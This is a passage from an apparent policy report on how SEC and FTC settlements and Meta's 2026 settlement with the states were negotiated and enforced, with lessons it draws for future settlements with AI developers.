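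Neither consequence matters much if nobody checks whether firms comply. An SEC spokesperson said in 2011 that the agency did not, as a matter of practice, check whether firms kept their settlements (Bloxham, 2011, *Big bank SEC settlements*). Federal judge Jed Rakoff observed that year that the SEC had not tried to enforce one of these injunctions against a financial institution for at least ten years. Courts are also reluctant to punish a breach of an order that merely repeats a statute.

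Robert Khuzami, then the SEC's enforcement director, told Wyatt that the promises did deter firms, because commissioners considered a firm's history when they set its next penalty. He called this "a thumb on the scale". This escalation is less predictable than EPA's, because a bank could only guess how much an old promise would add to its next settlement.

A promise not to mislead investors adds less at the SEC than a promise not to deceive would at the FTC, because the SEC can already fine a company for a first deception. For an AI developer, promising not to mislead investors about safety would on its own change very little. A requirement to hire an independent assessor would change more, because the law does not otherwise require one.

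### The Citigroup dispute

In October 2011 the SEC accused Citigroup of misleading investors in a complex mortgage investment while betting against it. Citigroup agreed to pay $285 million without admitting liability, as The Conversation's *SEC slugs Citigroup $285m but Wall Street reform nowhere near finished* (2011) reports. The payment consisted of $160 million in profits, $30 million in interest and a $95 million penalty. Citigroup also accepted an injunction against future violations and agreed to tighten its reviews of similar deals for three years.

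The SEC had charged only negligence, which capped the penalty at the first-tier amount or Citigroup's $160 million gain, whichever was greater. The $95 million penalty was 59% of that gain, a 41% discount from nominal exposure unless a court would have counted thousands of separate violations. The discount was far smaller than in the Meta and Old Dutch Mustard cases, mostly because the ceiling was closer to a realistic award. But investors had lost more than $700 million, and Judge Rakoff, who had to approve the injunction, thought the penalty was pocket change for a bank of Citigroup's size.

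In 2011, Judge Jed Rakoff refused to approve the SEC's settlement with Citigroup, mainly because nobody had established any facts. Without an admission or a trial, he said, he could not know whether the injunction had any basis in fact. He called the SEC's practice of settling without admissions "hallowed by history, but not by reason" (quoted in Winship and Robbennolt 2018, *An Empirical Study of Admissions in SEC Settlements*).

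The federal appeals court in New York overturned his decision in June 2014. It held that a judge may not make the SEC prove its allegations before approving a settlement, since "consent decrees are primarily about pragmatism". A judge should approve a consent decree that is fair and reasonable, and can check four things:

- whether the decree is lawful;
- whether its terms are clear, including how the court will enforce them;
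- whether it resolves the claims in the complaint;
- whether the two sides colluded improperly.

If the decree includes an injunction, the judge must also check that it would not harm the public interest, for example by preventing victims from bringing their own suits. But the appeals court ruled that judges should not consider whether a settlement is "adequate", the test Rakoff had used to criticize the size of the payment. He approved the original terms in August 2014, writing that the appeals court had left him with "nothing but sour grapes".

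Under this rule, a judge could send back an AI settlement that required "appropriate safety testing" without saying which tests or who would check them. The judge could not reject it on the grounds that the penalty was too small or that the developer had admitted nothing. The decision binds only federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, but judges elsewhere often follow it. An agency can also avoid this review by settling through its own consent order.

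### Speed, certainty and scarce staff

The Citigroup case provides some of the best arguments for settling. Rakoff's refusal to approve the settlement delayed it by more than two and a half years, and Citigroup then paid the same $285 million. The SEC took a former Citigroup employee, Brian Stoker, to trial over the same investment, and a jury cleared him in July 2012. If the SEC had also tried and lost its case against the bank, the investors would have received nothing from it.

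Settling also lets the SEC bring more cases. Velikonja reports that the SEC took about 21 months on average to file a case after opening an inquiry, and trials add to that. Of the 1,047 defendants the SEC charged with new securities violations in the 2014 fiscal year, 52% had settled before it filed. SEC officials told Wyatt that settling cost far less than taking wealthy Wall Street firms to court and risking defeat.

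Becker (2012), in *What More Can Be Done to Deter Violations of the Federal Securities Laws?*, argues that larger sanctions would probably achieve little and that the SEC should concentrate on making punishment faster and more likely. Becker, a former SEC general counsel, drew on 35 years of legal practice rather than a study, but his view fits the evidence from the paper mills. His argument supports settling quickly but not accepting weak terms, because a quick settlement can include an independent assessor as easily as a promise to obey the law.

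### Admissions of wrongdoing

In 2013 the SEC announced that it would start requiring admissions in some cases, such as those that had harmed many investors. In one of the first, JPMorgan Chase paid $200 million and admitted breaking the law in connection with its $6 billion "London Whale" trading loss.

Winship and Robbennolt searched SEC announcements for the 2010 to 2017 fiscal years and read the underlying agreements. They found 96 settlements with admissions, by 58 individuals and 65 companies or other organizations. Only 12 came before the new policy, and the other 84 equaled about 2.6% of the enforcement actions the SEC filed from 2014 to 2017. They counted any admission, including admissions of fact alone, but excluded proceedings that only followed up on an earlier case.

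| Among the 96 settlements | Number |
|---|---|
| Admitted breaking the law, in general or specific terms | 62 |
| Admitted something about state of mind, such as knowledge or recklessness | 50 |
| Involved a target that also faced a criminal case | 24 |
| Included no civil penalty | 35 |

The median payment was about $1.5 million. Seven settlements, all with companies, exceeded $100 million, so large exposure did not prevent the SEC from getting an admission. In most cases, however, the SEC did not ask for one.

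Some lawyers had predicted that demands for admissions would lead to fewer settlements and more trials. Rosenfeld notes in *Admissions in SEC Enforcement Cases* that the SEC was still reporting record enforcement numbers more than four years later. This is weak evidence against that prediction, since so few defendants had to admit anything.

Private plaintiffs can use a defendant's admission against it, so an AI developer facing hundreds of private suits might accept an expensive safety commitment to avoid an admission. A regulator that offers every defendant a settlement without admissions gives up this bargaining leverage and gets nothing in return.

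In May 2026 the SEC also dropped its policy, in place since 1972, of refusing to settle with defendants who wanted to keep denying its allegations in public. A company can now pay, promise to obey the law and still tell its customers that it did nothing wrong. The SEC's reasons were that most federal agencies have no such rule and that dropping it would make settling easier and save resources, according to its announcement in Newsfile's *SEC Rescinds Policy Regarding Denials of Settlements in Enforcement Actions* (2026). The SEC will not enforce the no-denial clauses in old settlements either, though it can still require admissions, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *SEC Formally Rescinds 'No Deny' Settlement Policy* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *SEC 'Gag Rule' Cancelation Removes a Settlement Bargaining Chip* (2026) describes the change as a loss of bargaining power.

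### What the enforcement statistics hide

Velikonja reviewed all 9,679 enforcement actions that the SEC listed from 2000 to 2014. The annual total rose by 50%, from 503 to 755, but much of the rise came from counting the same misconduct more than once. For example, after winning an injunction against a stockbroker, the SEC would often open a new proceeding to bar the broker from the industry and count both. In 2014 it investigated one man's scheme involving 20 sham mining companies and reported 20 actions.

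The SEC was also bringing more cases against companies for failing to file periodic reports, and such cases are easy to win and carry no fine. Excluding them, along with repeat proceedings and contempt cases, enforcement was roughly flat from 2002 to 2014. The monetary total was also overstated, because the SEC collected about half of the $4.16 billion it ordered in 2014.

The SEC reported a record $17.9 billion in monetary orders for fiscal year 2025, but $14.9 billion of that came from one old fraud case, the Ponzi scheme run by Robert Allen Stanford, according to Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results* (2026). Without that case and sums already satisfied elsewhere, the total was about $2.7 billion, based on amounts in Orrick's *SEC releases fiscal year 2025 enforcement results* (2026). The SEC filed 456 actions, the fewest in at least 20 years (Meharban, Esmaili and Cohen,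 2026). More than half were filed before President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, according to Foley.

The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Rationalizing Enforcement in the U.S. Financial System* (2026), which covers ten federal authorities and the states, concludes instead that total actions and penalties have been rising in recent years. The Committee, a partly corporate-funded research group with members from finance, business, law and academia, generally argues for restraint. It objects that agencies have almost unlimited discretion over the size of penalties, and it wants them to adopt written principles.

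Without a formula like EPA's, both sides in a securities case tend to look to the last settlement. Beginning in fiscal year 2022, the SEC brought 95 cases over poor record-keeping, with $2.3 billion in penalties, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Many of the cases involved bankers who had discussed business in private text messages that their firms did not keep. JPMorgan's securities unit paid $125 million in December 2021, and in September 2022 eight other large financial groups each paid the same amount.

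Neither nominal exposure nor the expected judgment easily explains why banks of different sizes paid the same amount. That amount looks like a customary price. But the customary terms were fairly strict, since the firms had to admit the facts and hire compliance consultants, as JPMorgan had. The first settlement over a new kind of violation can therefore set a pattern for the conduct terms as well as the payment.

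### False claims about AI

The SEC has also brought cases against companies that exaggerated their use of AI, a practice lawyers call AI washing. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $225,000 and $175,000 to settle charges that they had claimed to use AI in ways they did not. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases when contractors in the Philippines did most of the work.

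Presto Automation, which sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants, settled with the SEC in January 2025. According to the SEC's order, as summarized in DLA Piper's *SEC settlement highlights continued enforcement focus on AI washing* (2025), Presto told investors that the technology was its own when another company owned it. It later introduced its own version and said that this removed the need for human order takers, although workers in the Philippines and India were handling the vast majority of orders.

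Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC required only that it stop breaking the law, and did not impose a penalty, order disgorgement or require a consultant. The order cited Presto's financial condition, its cooperation and the steps it had already taken to fix the problem.

Presto's finances may explain why the SEC did not fine it, but they are a weaker reason for the lack of conduct terms. The SEC could have required Presto to publish the share of orders that humans handled, which would have cost little and let investors check the company's later claims.

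None of the three settlements made a company change its AI system, whereas the FTC has made some companies delete their models. The SEC's job is to protect investors, so it would have to show that a false claim about a model's safety mattered to people buying the developer's securities. If it could, the maximum penalty might be large, because a developer that raised billions on the claim could have gained that much. The conduct terms would probably still cover what the developer tells investors rather than how it tests its models.

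## Evidence from Federal Trade Commission orders

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act, so it negotiates the first settlement with almost no penalty to threaten. If the company then breaks the order, its nominal exposure can run into trillions of dollars. Google, Twitter and Facebook all went through both stages, so the FTC's settlements with each company can be compared at low and high exposure. The comparison is rough because a company that has broken an order has also behaved worse than one facing its first complaint.

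### Why a first violation rarely brings a fine

Congress passed the FTC Act in 1914 mainly to stop bad practices rather than punish them. Under the original procedure, as described in an opinion of the US District Court for the District of Columbia, the FTC held a hearing, ordered the company to stop, and could go to court only if the company disobeyed. Congress later added fines for disobedience. The maximum is now $53,088 per violation, and each day of a continuing failure to obey counts as a separate violation.

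If an AI developer misleads 1 million users about the safety of its chatbot, it cannot be fined the first time. If it is already under an FTC order against such claims, and a court counts one violation per user, the maximum fine is about $53 billion.

Courts have accepted violation counts in the millions but have not imposed the maximum penalties that result. In 1981 a federal appeals court held that Reader's Digest had broken an FTC order once for each of 17.9 million mailings containing imitation checks. At $10,000 per violation, the maximum penalty was $179 billion. The court upheld a penalty of $1.75 million, about ten cents per mailing.

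Some federal laws on specific subjects allow a fine for a first violation. Two examples are COPPA, the children's privacy law, and a law on online subscriptions. Amazon agreed in September 2025 to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds under the subscription law. No federal law of this kind covers a general claim that an AI system is safe.

For decades the FTC also asked federal courts to make first offenders refund customers or give up their gains, relying on a section of the FTC Act that mentions only injunctions. The Supreme Court ended this in April 2021, ruling unanimously in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the section did not authorize such payments. The case involved a payday lender, Scott Tucker, whom a lower court had ordered to pay $1.27 billion. The FTC said it had used the section to return $11.2 billion to consumers in the five years before the ruling.

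The FTC can still seek refunds, but more slowly. It must first win an administrative order and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A developer that overstated how thoroughly it had tested a model could dispute the second point for years. A first FTC settlement therefore tends to consist of conduct terms and little or no money.

### Google and Twitter

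Google's first order followed the 2010 launch of Buzz, a social network that it built from Gmail users' contacts. The FTC finalized the order in October 2011. Google paid nothing but agreed not to misrepresent its privacy practices, to run a privacy program, and to have an outside assessor review the program every two years for 20 years.

Google soon breached the order by telling users of Apple's Safari browser that the default settings would block its tracking cookies, then placing the cookies anyway. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford graduate student, exposed the workaround in February 2012. That August, Google agreed to disable the cookies and pay $22.5 million, then the largest penalty the FTC had obtained for breach of an order. The payment equaled about five hours of Google's 2011 revenue. It also equaled the maximum penalty of $16,000 per violation for about 1,400 violations, although Safari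 had many millions of users.

Still, without the 2011 order, the FTC could not have fined Google for the false statement at all.

The FTC's first order against Twitter, in March 2011, came after hackers took control of the company's internal systems twice in 2009 and sent messages from other people's accounts, including Barack Obama's. Twitter paid nothing and agreed to a security program, outside assessments and a 20-year ban on misleading users about security and privacy. From 2013 to 2019, it asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to protect their accounts, but also used them to target advertising.

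The FTC alleged that Twitter had targeted ads using phone numbers and email addresses that more than 140 million users had provided for account security. At the 2022 maximum of $46,517 per violation, one violation per user would have meant a nominal exposure of about $6.5 trillion. Twitter paid $150 million in May 2022, roughly $1 per user. It also agreed to let people secure their accounts without a phone number, limit employees' access to personal data, and run a broader privacy and security program.

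Elon Musk bought Twitter five months after the order, and several senior privacy and security officers resigned. According to a 2024 letter from Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, Musk had told staff to give an outside writer full access to Twitter's systems. Long-serving security employees intervened, and Twitter staff looked up the information instead. They might have protected the data without the order, but it gave them a legal reason to resist Musk.

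### Facebook's $5 billion settlement

Facebook's first order, which the FTC finalized in August 2012, also required no payment. It barred Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy controls and required the company to get users' consent before sharing data beyond what their settings allowed. Facebook also had to run a privacy program with outside assessments for 20 years. Only four months later, according to the FTC, Facebook removed a notice that apps could collect data from users' friends.

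In March 2018, newspapers reported that a personality-quiz app had collected data on some 50 million people, mostly friends of those who took the quiz, and that the data had reached Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook later put the number at up to 87 million. Journalists multiplied 50 million by the maximum fine of about $40,000 to get a theoretical penalty of $2 trillion.

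Facebook told investors in April 2019 that it expected to pay between $3 billion and $5 billion. In July it agreed to pay $5 billion, which was 9% of its 2018 revenue and 99.75% less than the theoretical $2 trillion. Its shares rose almost 2% on the day the figure was first reported, which suggests that investors had feared something worse or were glad to see the matter closed. Facebook paid when the order took effect in April 2020 (Meta, 2026).

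The new order also changed how the company makes decisions about privacy:

- Independent directors had to form a privacy committee, and Mark Zuckerberg, the controlling shareholder, could not remove them by himself.
- Zuckerberg and designated compliance officers had to certify compliance regularly, with personal civil and criminal liability for false certifications.
- Facebook had to review the privacy risks of each new or modified product before release and document its decisions.
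- The FTC gained the power to approve or remove the assessor, who had to test the program independently instead of relying mainly on management's statements.

Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. Rohit Chopra objected that it left in place the business model that had led to the violations, collecting data for targeted advertising, and released Facebook from claims the FTC had not fully investigated. He also thought Facebook might have gained more than $5 billion from its violations. Rebecca Slaughter wanted the agency to sue both Facebook and Zuckerberg.

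The majority, Joseph Simons, Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson, argued that the settlement gave the FTC a larger fine and stronger terms than it could expect from a trial. They thought no judge was likely to impose a fine anywhere near the settlement's $5 billion, or to let the FTC redesign the company's governance.

A New Mexico judge's ruling in October 2026 casts doubt on the first part of that argument. Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial* reports that the judge ordered Meta to pay the state $25 billion for lies about its data privacy practices, including after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. That is five times the FTC's penalty and nearly 60 times the largest of the first awards against companies described earlier. The state's case covered other conduct too, and an appeals court may reduce the award. But the ruling shows that at least one judge would order a company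 to pay far more than $5 billion, and that a federal settlement did not protect Meta from the states.

### The attempt to tighten the Facebook order

In May 2023 the FTC accused Meta, Facebook's parent company, of breaking both earlier orders. Its *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* proposed much stricter terms. Meta would be barred from making money from the data of users under 18, would face limits on facial recognition, and could not release new products until its assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy program fully complied. For an AI developer, the last term would in effect let an outside assessor hold back a model's release.

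Instead of seeking another fine from Meta, the FTC used its power to reopen its own orders, which does not require the company's agreement. The commissioners voted 3–0 for the proposal, but Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya questioned whether the restriction on minors' data was closely enough related to the earlier violations, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data*.

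Meta has fought the proposal for three and a half years. It first argued that only a court could revise the settlement. Judge Timothy Kelly, who had approved the $5 billion deal, disagreed in November 2023. He reasoned that he had not kept jurisdiction over an agreement that was merely attached to his judgment (MediaPost, *Judge Sides With FTC In Fight With Meta Over Teens' Data*). Meta then sued on constitutional grounds. The D.C. Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, refused to halt the FTC's proceeding while that suit was pending and noted that Meta had waived its right to challenge the 2020 order.

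In January 2025 the FTC ruled that it had the authority to modify its settlement order with Meta. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner who now chairs the agency, agreed with much of the ruling in his *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025). An appeals court revived Meta's lawsuit that May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision* (2025). In April 2026 the government argued that Meta had signed the settlement knowing that the law let the FTC change its orders, as summarized in MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt* (2026). In November 2026 Meta's lawyer told a federal judge that his court, not the FTC, had exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. None of the proposed changes is in force.

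The dispute matters for AI settlements because both sides have reasonable concerns. A regulator needs to be able to update an order when the technology changes, which in AI can happen within months. But a company will pay less to settle, and resist strict terms harder, if the regulator can add new ones later. The two sides could agree in advance on which events would allow the regulator to reopen an order, such as a serious incident or a failed assessment.

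### What the assessors checked

Outside assessments were the main way the FTC was supposed to learn whether companies were complying. Journalists often called them audits, but Chris Hoofnagle, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in *Assessing the Federal Trade Commission's Privacy Assessments* (2016) that they were much weaker. An auditor measures a company against a standard set by someone else, whereas in an assessment the company can choose the standard.

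A company could, for example, define its privacy program as staff training plus a legal review of new products. An assessor who confirmed that both took place would certify the program, even if an outside app could copy the data of every user's friends.

The lawyer Megan Gray studied the assessors' reports in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018). She found that they relied heavily on statements by the companies' own managers, and that redactions made it hard for the public to judge the assessors' work. Some of the reasoning was circular, because it used management's assertion that the controls worked as evidence that they did.

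Facebook's assessor, the accounting firm PwC, concluded in its report for February 2015 to February 2017 that the company's privacy controls were working effectively. During that period, in December 2015, Facebook learned from an article in *The Guardian* that Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data.

No assessor revealed any of the three breaches. A graduate student discovered Google's, journalists and a former Cambridge Analytica employee exposed the Facebook leak, and in 2019 Twitter disclosed its own misuse of phone numbers. As with Volkswagen, outsiders detected more than the official checks did.

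The 2020 Facebook order fixed some of these weaknesses by requiring the assessor to gather facts, take samples and run tests. The change seems to have helped, since the new assessor reported gaps and weaknesses in Meta's privacy program to the FTC, which drew partly on those findings for its 2023 accusations. Meta disputes the accusations, and no court has ruled on them.

### What the second step added

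| Company | First order | Second step | Payment at second step | Share of previous year's revenue | Main new conduct terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2011, no payment | August 2012 | $22.5 million | 0.06% | Disable the tracking cookies |
| Twitter | March 2011, no payment | May 2022 | $150 million | 3% | Limits on use of and access to data, broader program |
| Facebook | August 2012, no payment | July 2019 | $5 billion | 9% | Board committee, personal certifications, product reviews, stronger assessor |

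The second step produced a payment in all three cases, but strict conduct terms only in Facebook's. Google's nominal exposure was also enormous, at $16 billion for every million Safari users, yet it had to do little more than undo the breach. The size of the theoretical penalty therefore cannot explain the difference. Facebook faced hearings in Congress, investigations in several countries and alleged violations across the company, while Google's case concerned one false statement about one browser.

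The conduct terms in Facebook's order probably cost the company as much as the fine. According to MediaPost, a spokesperson said in 2023 that the company's investment in its privacy program since 2019 would reach $5 billion by the end of that year. The company would have spent some of that without an order, since European privacy law also requires such a program.

The threat of fines did not prevent the breaches. All three began within about two years of the company's first order, when its lawyers almost certainly remembered it. The penalties also came slowly, almost seven years after the first order for Facebook and more than 11 years after it for Twitter. By then Twitter had used the phone numbers for six years. A company deciding whether to start such a practice would have given the penalty much less weight because it was distant and uncertain.

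### Orders to delete models

The FTC can impose one conduct term that may be expensive even in a first case. It requires a company to delete improperly collected data and the models and algorithms built with that data. The cost depends on the value of the models, not on the number of violations.

The first such order, in December 2019, was against Cambridge Analytica. The firm had gone bankrupt and did not contest the case, so the order had no practical effect on it and served only as a trial of the wording. In 2021 the FTC used similar terms against Everalbum, a photo-storage app that had trained facial recognition models on customers' pictures and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum paid no fine but had to delete the photos and the models. The company, by then called Paravision, said it had already released a newer model that did not use the photos, which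 made the deletion requirement much less burdensome than it sounded.

WW, formerly Weight Watchers, settled in 2022 over Kurbo, a weight-loss app that children as young as eight used without their parents' consent. Because COPPA applied, the FTC could fine a first violation, and WW paid $1.5 million. It also had to destroy any models it had built from the children's data.

Model deletion is harder to apply to a large language model, which a developer trains on trillions of words from many sources. Nobody has a dependable method for removing one group's data from a trained model, so a deletion order could require the developer to discard a system that cost billions of dollars. That would give the FTC leverage in a first case, when it has no fine to threaten. But a court might find it disproportionate to destroy such a model over a small share of its training data, and that possibility would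 weaken the threat. Deletion orders also deal with how a developer got its data, so they would not address the danger of a model trained entirely on lawful data.

### Rite Aid and testing before use

The FTC order that comes closest to a safety commitment for an AI system is the one against Rite Aid, a drugstore chain that used facial recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. In one five-day period, the system matched a single stored image to shoppers more than 900 times, in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle.

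The December 2023 settlement barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and the algorithms it had built from them. Before using any other automated biometric security system, Rite Aid had to assess the risks to customers and test the system's accuracy in realistic conditions. It then had to keep monitoring the system, and shut it down if it could not control the risks. An AI developer could agree to nearly the same steps for a new model.

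The fines Rite Aid could have faced cannot explain these terms. The FTC alleged that the company had also violated a 2010 data security order, so it could have sought fines, but Rite Aid had filed for bankruptcy two months earlier and the settlement included no payment. Rite Aid had stopped using facial recognition in 2020, so the ban had little effect on it. The chain closed its last stores in 2025, before anyone could tell whether the testing rules worked.

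### An order that lasted a year

Rytr, a small company, sold an AI writing assistant that could generate customer reviews from a few words of input. The FTC alleged in September 2024 that some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews, and that the feature's likely only use was to deceive shoppers, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. In the final order that December, Rytr agreed to stop offering any service that generated reviews or testimonials.

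Ferguson and another Republican commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, dissented. Ferguson argued that the law required proof of substantial injury, and that the FTC should not punish the maker of a general-purpose tool because customers might misuse it (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*). By December 2025 Ferguson was chair, and the White House had told the agency to review its past orders for burdens on AI innovation. The FTC voted 2–0 to set the Rytr order aside, and Rytr agreed. According to the FTC's announcement, the agency found that the original complaint had not described a violation and that the order unduly burdened the AI industry.

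The original case was open to question, and the FTC has reopened and set aside a final order on its own initiative only one or two other times in 20 years, according to Mondaq's *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence*. Even so, its decision to set aside this order, which no judge had to approve, shows how little protects an agency order when the agency changes its mind and the company is happy to be released.

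A consent decree is harder to undo. TikTok's predecessor, Musical.ly, accepted one in a 2019 children's privacy case, and the government sued TikTok in 2024, alleging that it had violated the decree. On September 21, 2026, a federal judge refused to approve a new settlement that would have cancelled the decree, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026).

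### The FTC and AI companies in 2026

The FTC under Ferguson has mostly left the abilities of AI products alone and pursued companies that lie about them, a policy that Holland & Knight (2026) call a "dual approach". Between 2024 and May 2026, the agency filed 13 cases over false AI claims, according to DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026). The thirteenth was against Cox Media Group and two other marketing firms over a supposedly AI-powered service called "Active Listening". The three paid a total of $930,000 under final orders in August, according to the FTC (2026).

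Air AI, a startup accused of misleading small businesses about what they could earn, accepted an $18 million judgment in 2026. The FTC suspended most of it because the company and its owners could not afford it, and they will pay $50,000, CFO Dive reports. That is 99.7% less than the judgment, which was already a negotiated figure. The settlement also bans Air AI and its owners from selling business opportunities, a restriction that applies whether or not they can pay.

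None of these settlements covers how a developer tests or releases a model. The FTC may get a chance to negotiate such terms in the investigation it opened in the summer of 2026 into OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Ruberry (2026) reports in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that the investigation became public on September 30, a day after AI leaders signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that on October 14 the agency sent each company a demand, more than 50 pages long, for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy.

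Ferguson's view of liability, or at least his emphasis, has shifted with the incidents. According to Zweifel-Keegan, in September 2026 Ferguson compared AI agents to tools, rejected the idea that companies can blame them, and said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan also expects the FTC to enforce the White House commitments, which it could do by arguing that a developer deceived the public by breaking a public promise. But a first broken promise would normally lead only to an order, and the FTC could fine the developer only for violating that order.

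Anthropic nevertheless takes the investigation seriously. It was preparing to sell shares to the public when the FTC demanded testimony from its executives on October 26, and it warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Companies list even unlikely risks in investor disclosures, so the warning doesn't mean Anthropic expects these outcomes. But it does suggest that an FTC order could matter to a developer that faces no fine, especially one whose investors want the investigation resolved.

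The FTC's 2020 order against Meta suggests how such an order could matter years later. The order was about social media, but it required Meta to review new products. In October 2025 the Center for Digital Democracy (2025), an advocacy group, cited that duty when it asked the FTC to act on Meta's plan to use people's conversations with its AI chatbot for advertising. An order that required OpenAI or Anthropic to test each new model and document the results could likewise give critics a specific duty to cite. If the FTC wanted to keep a later chair from cancelling it as easily as the Rytr order, it could ask a federal court to enter the settlement as a consent decree.

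## The 2026 settlement between Meta and the states

In 2026, seven years after Facebook's $5 billion settlement with the FTC, its parent company Meta settled with the states. The case is the clearest recent test of how a very large theoretical penalty affects a settlement, because both the sum at stake and the terms of the deal are public. It concerns Facebook and Instagram, so it is better evidence about how a rich technology company bargains than about AI.

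### From complaint to settlement

The states sued Meta in federal court on October 24, 2023. According to the *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), the two sides negotiated for more than two years, with lawyers and technical experts taking part. The trial began on August 18, 2026, with four states presenting consumer-law claims and about two dozen others pursuing claims under COPPA, the children's privacy law.

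The jury heard two Meta whistleblowers and the states' psychology expert. According to the Daily Journal, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified briefly at the end of Tuesday, August 25, and was due back the next morning. The parties filed their settlement on Wednesday instead. The rest of Mosseri's testimony would have been under oath, and the families and school districts still suing Meta could have tried to use it.

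IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion-dollar settlement* reports that the deal also halted a separate trial that Tennessee's attorney general had brought. Florida, New Mexico and Texas are the only states that did not join.

### How the payment compares with the claims

Two figures for the states' claims circulated before the settlement. Meta told the court that the states were seeking $1.4 trillion. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a description of the four trial states as "seeking roughly $200 billion in penalties". The second figure may not come from any count of violations, since it is about the same as Meta's annual revenue, which California's attorney general had mentioned when reporters pressed him for a number.

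Meta will pay at most $17.1 billion, of which about $12 billion is guaranteed. Comparing $17.1 billion with either claim is misleading because only four states made those claims, while the money is shared among 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Under the agreement's payment schedule, the four trial states are guaranteed about $2.85 billion and could receive up to about $4.08 billion.

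| Claim by the four trial states | Settlement sum compared with it | Share of the claim | Like for like? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion | $17.1 billion, all settling governments | 1.2% | No |
| $1.4 trillion | $4.08 billion, the four states' maximum | 0.3% | Yes |
| About $200 billion | $17.1 billion, all settling governments | 8.6% | No |
| About $200 billion | $4.08 billion, the four states' maximum | 2% | Yes |

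The true discount from nominal exposure is therefore even steeper than the headlines suggested, at about 99.7%.

Meta pays the guaranteed money in ten yearly instalments of about $1.2 billion. Each is 0.6% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion, or a little over two days of sales. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* reports that the first instalment was due by September 26, 2026, and that the others are due each January 15 from 2027. At a discount rate of 8% a year, the ten payments were worth about $9 billion on the day of the settlement. That is about 4.5% of a year's revenue, compared with 9% for the FTC's penalty, which Meta paid all at once.

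The settlement's tax treatment further lowers its cost to Meta. Companies generally cannot deduct a government fine, but they can deduct restitution. PPC Land reports that the states must tell the tax authorities that at least half of the payments are restitution and remediation. At the 21% federal corporate rate, deducting half of $12 billion would save Meta about $1.3 billion. A civil penalty imposed after trial would have brought no such saving.

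The expected judgment is a better benchmark than either claim, and a New Mexico case gave some indication of it just before the settlement. The state had sued Meta separately over the sexual exploitation of children on its apps and won a $375 million jury verdict in March. After a second phase of the trial, the judgment was worth $942 million, including five years of measures to reduce the harm, according to the New Mexico Legislature's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026).

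If each of the four trial states had won the same amount as New Mexico, the total would have been about $3.8 billion, close to the $4.08 billion maximum they can receive under the settlement. If awards had instead risen with population, the total would have been about $26 billion, more than six times that maximum. Both estimates are crude, because the claims were different and Meta might have won in Oakland. The awards described earlier in this report varied much less than the claims, which favours the lower estimate. In October, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a third case about data privacy, which favours the higher estimate, but Meta's negotiators could not have known about that order in August.

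### The rules for teenage users

Meta must treat a user as a teenager if the person's stated age, or the age Meta's software predicts, is between 13 and 17. The main limits apply by default, and only a parent can lift them. Some become stricter if Google, which owns YouTube, and TikTok accept similar terms.

| Rule | Meta alone | If Google and TikTok follow |
|---|---|---|
| Daily time on Facebook and Instagram combined | Two hours | One hour |
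| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |

Meta must also silence notifications overnight and during school hours, hide the number of likes on teenagers' posts, and offer them a chronological feed. It has to answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, according to the California Attorney General's Office. It must remove filters that simulate the results of cosmetic surgery.

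Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) presents the deal as an extension of Teen Accounts, the protections the company introduced in 2024. Those accounts already muted Instagram notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and reminded teenagers to close the app after an hour. Teenagers could ignore that reminder, but only a parent can lift the settlement's two-hour limit. The limit also costs Meta advertising revenue, so it is the term in the settlement closest to the expensive product change an AI regulator would want.

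The limits apply to a 14-year-old who claims to be 25 only if Meta's software detects the false age. The agreement therefore sets numerical ceilings on the error rates of Meta's age checks, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture*. It also requires Meta to develop a prototype model for detecting children under 13, and to train and test it within a year.

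### Whether the terms reach Meta's AI chatbots

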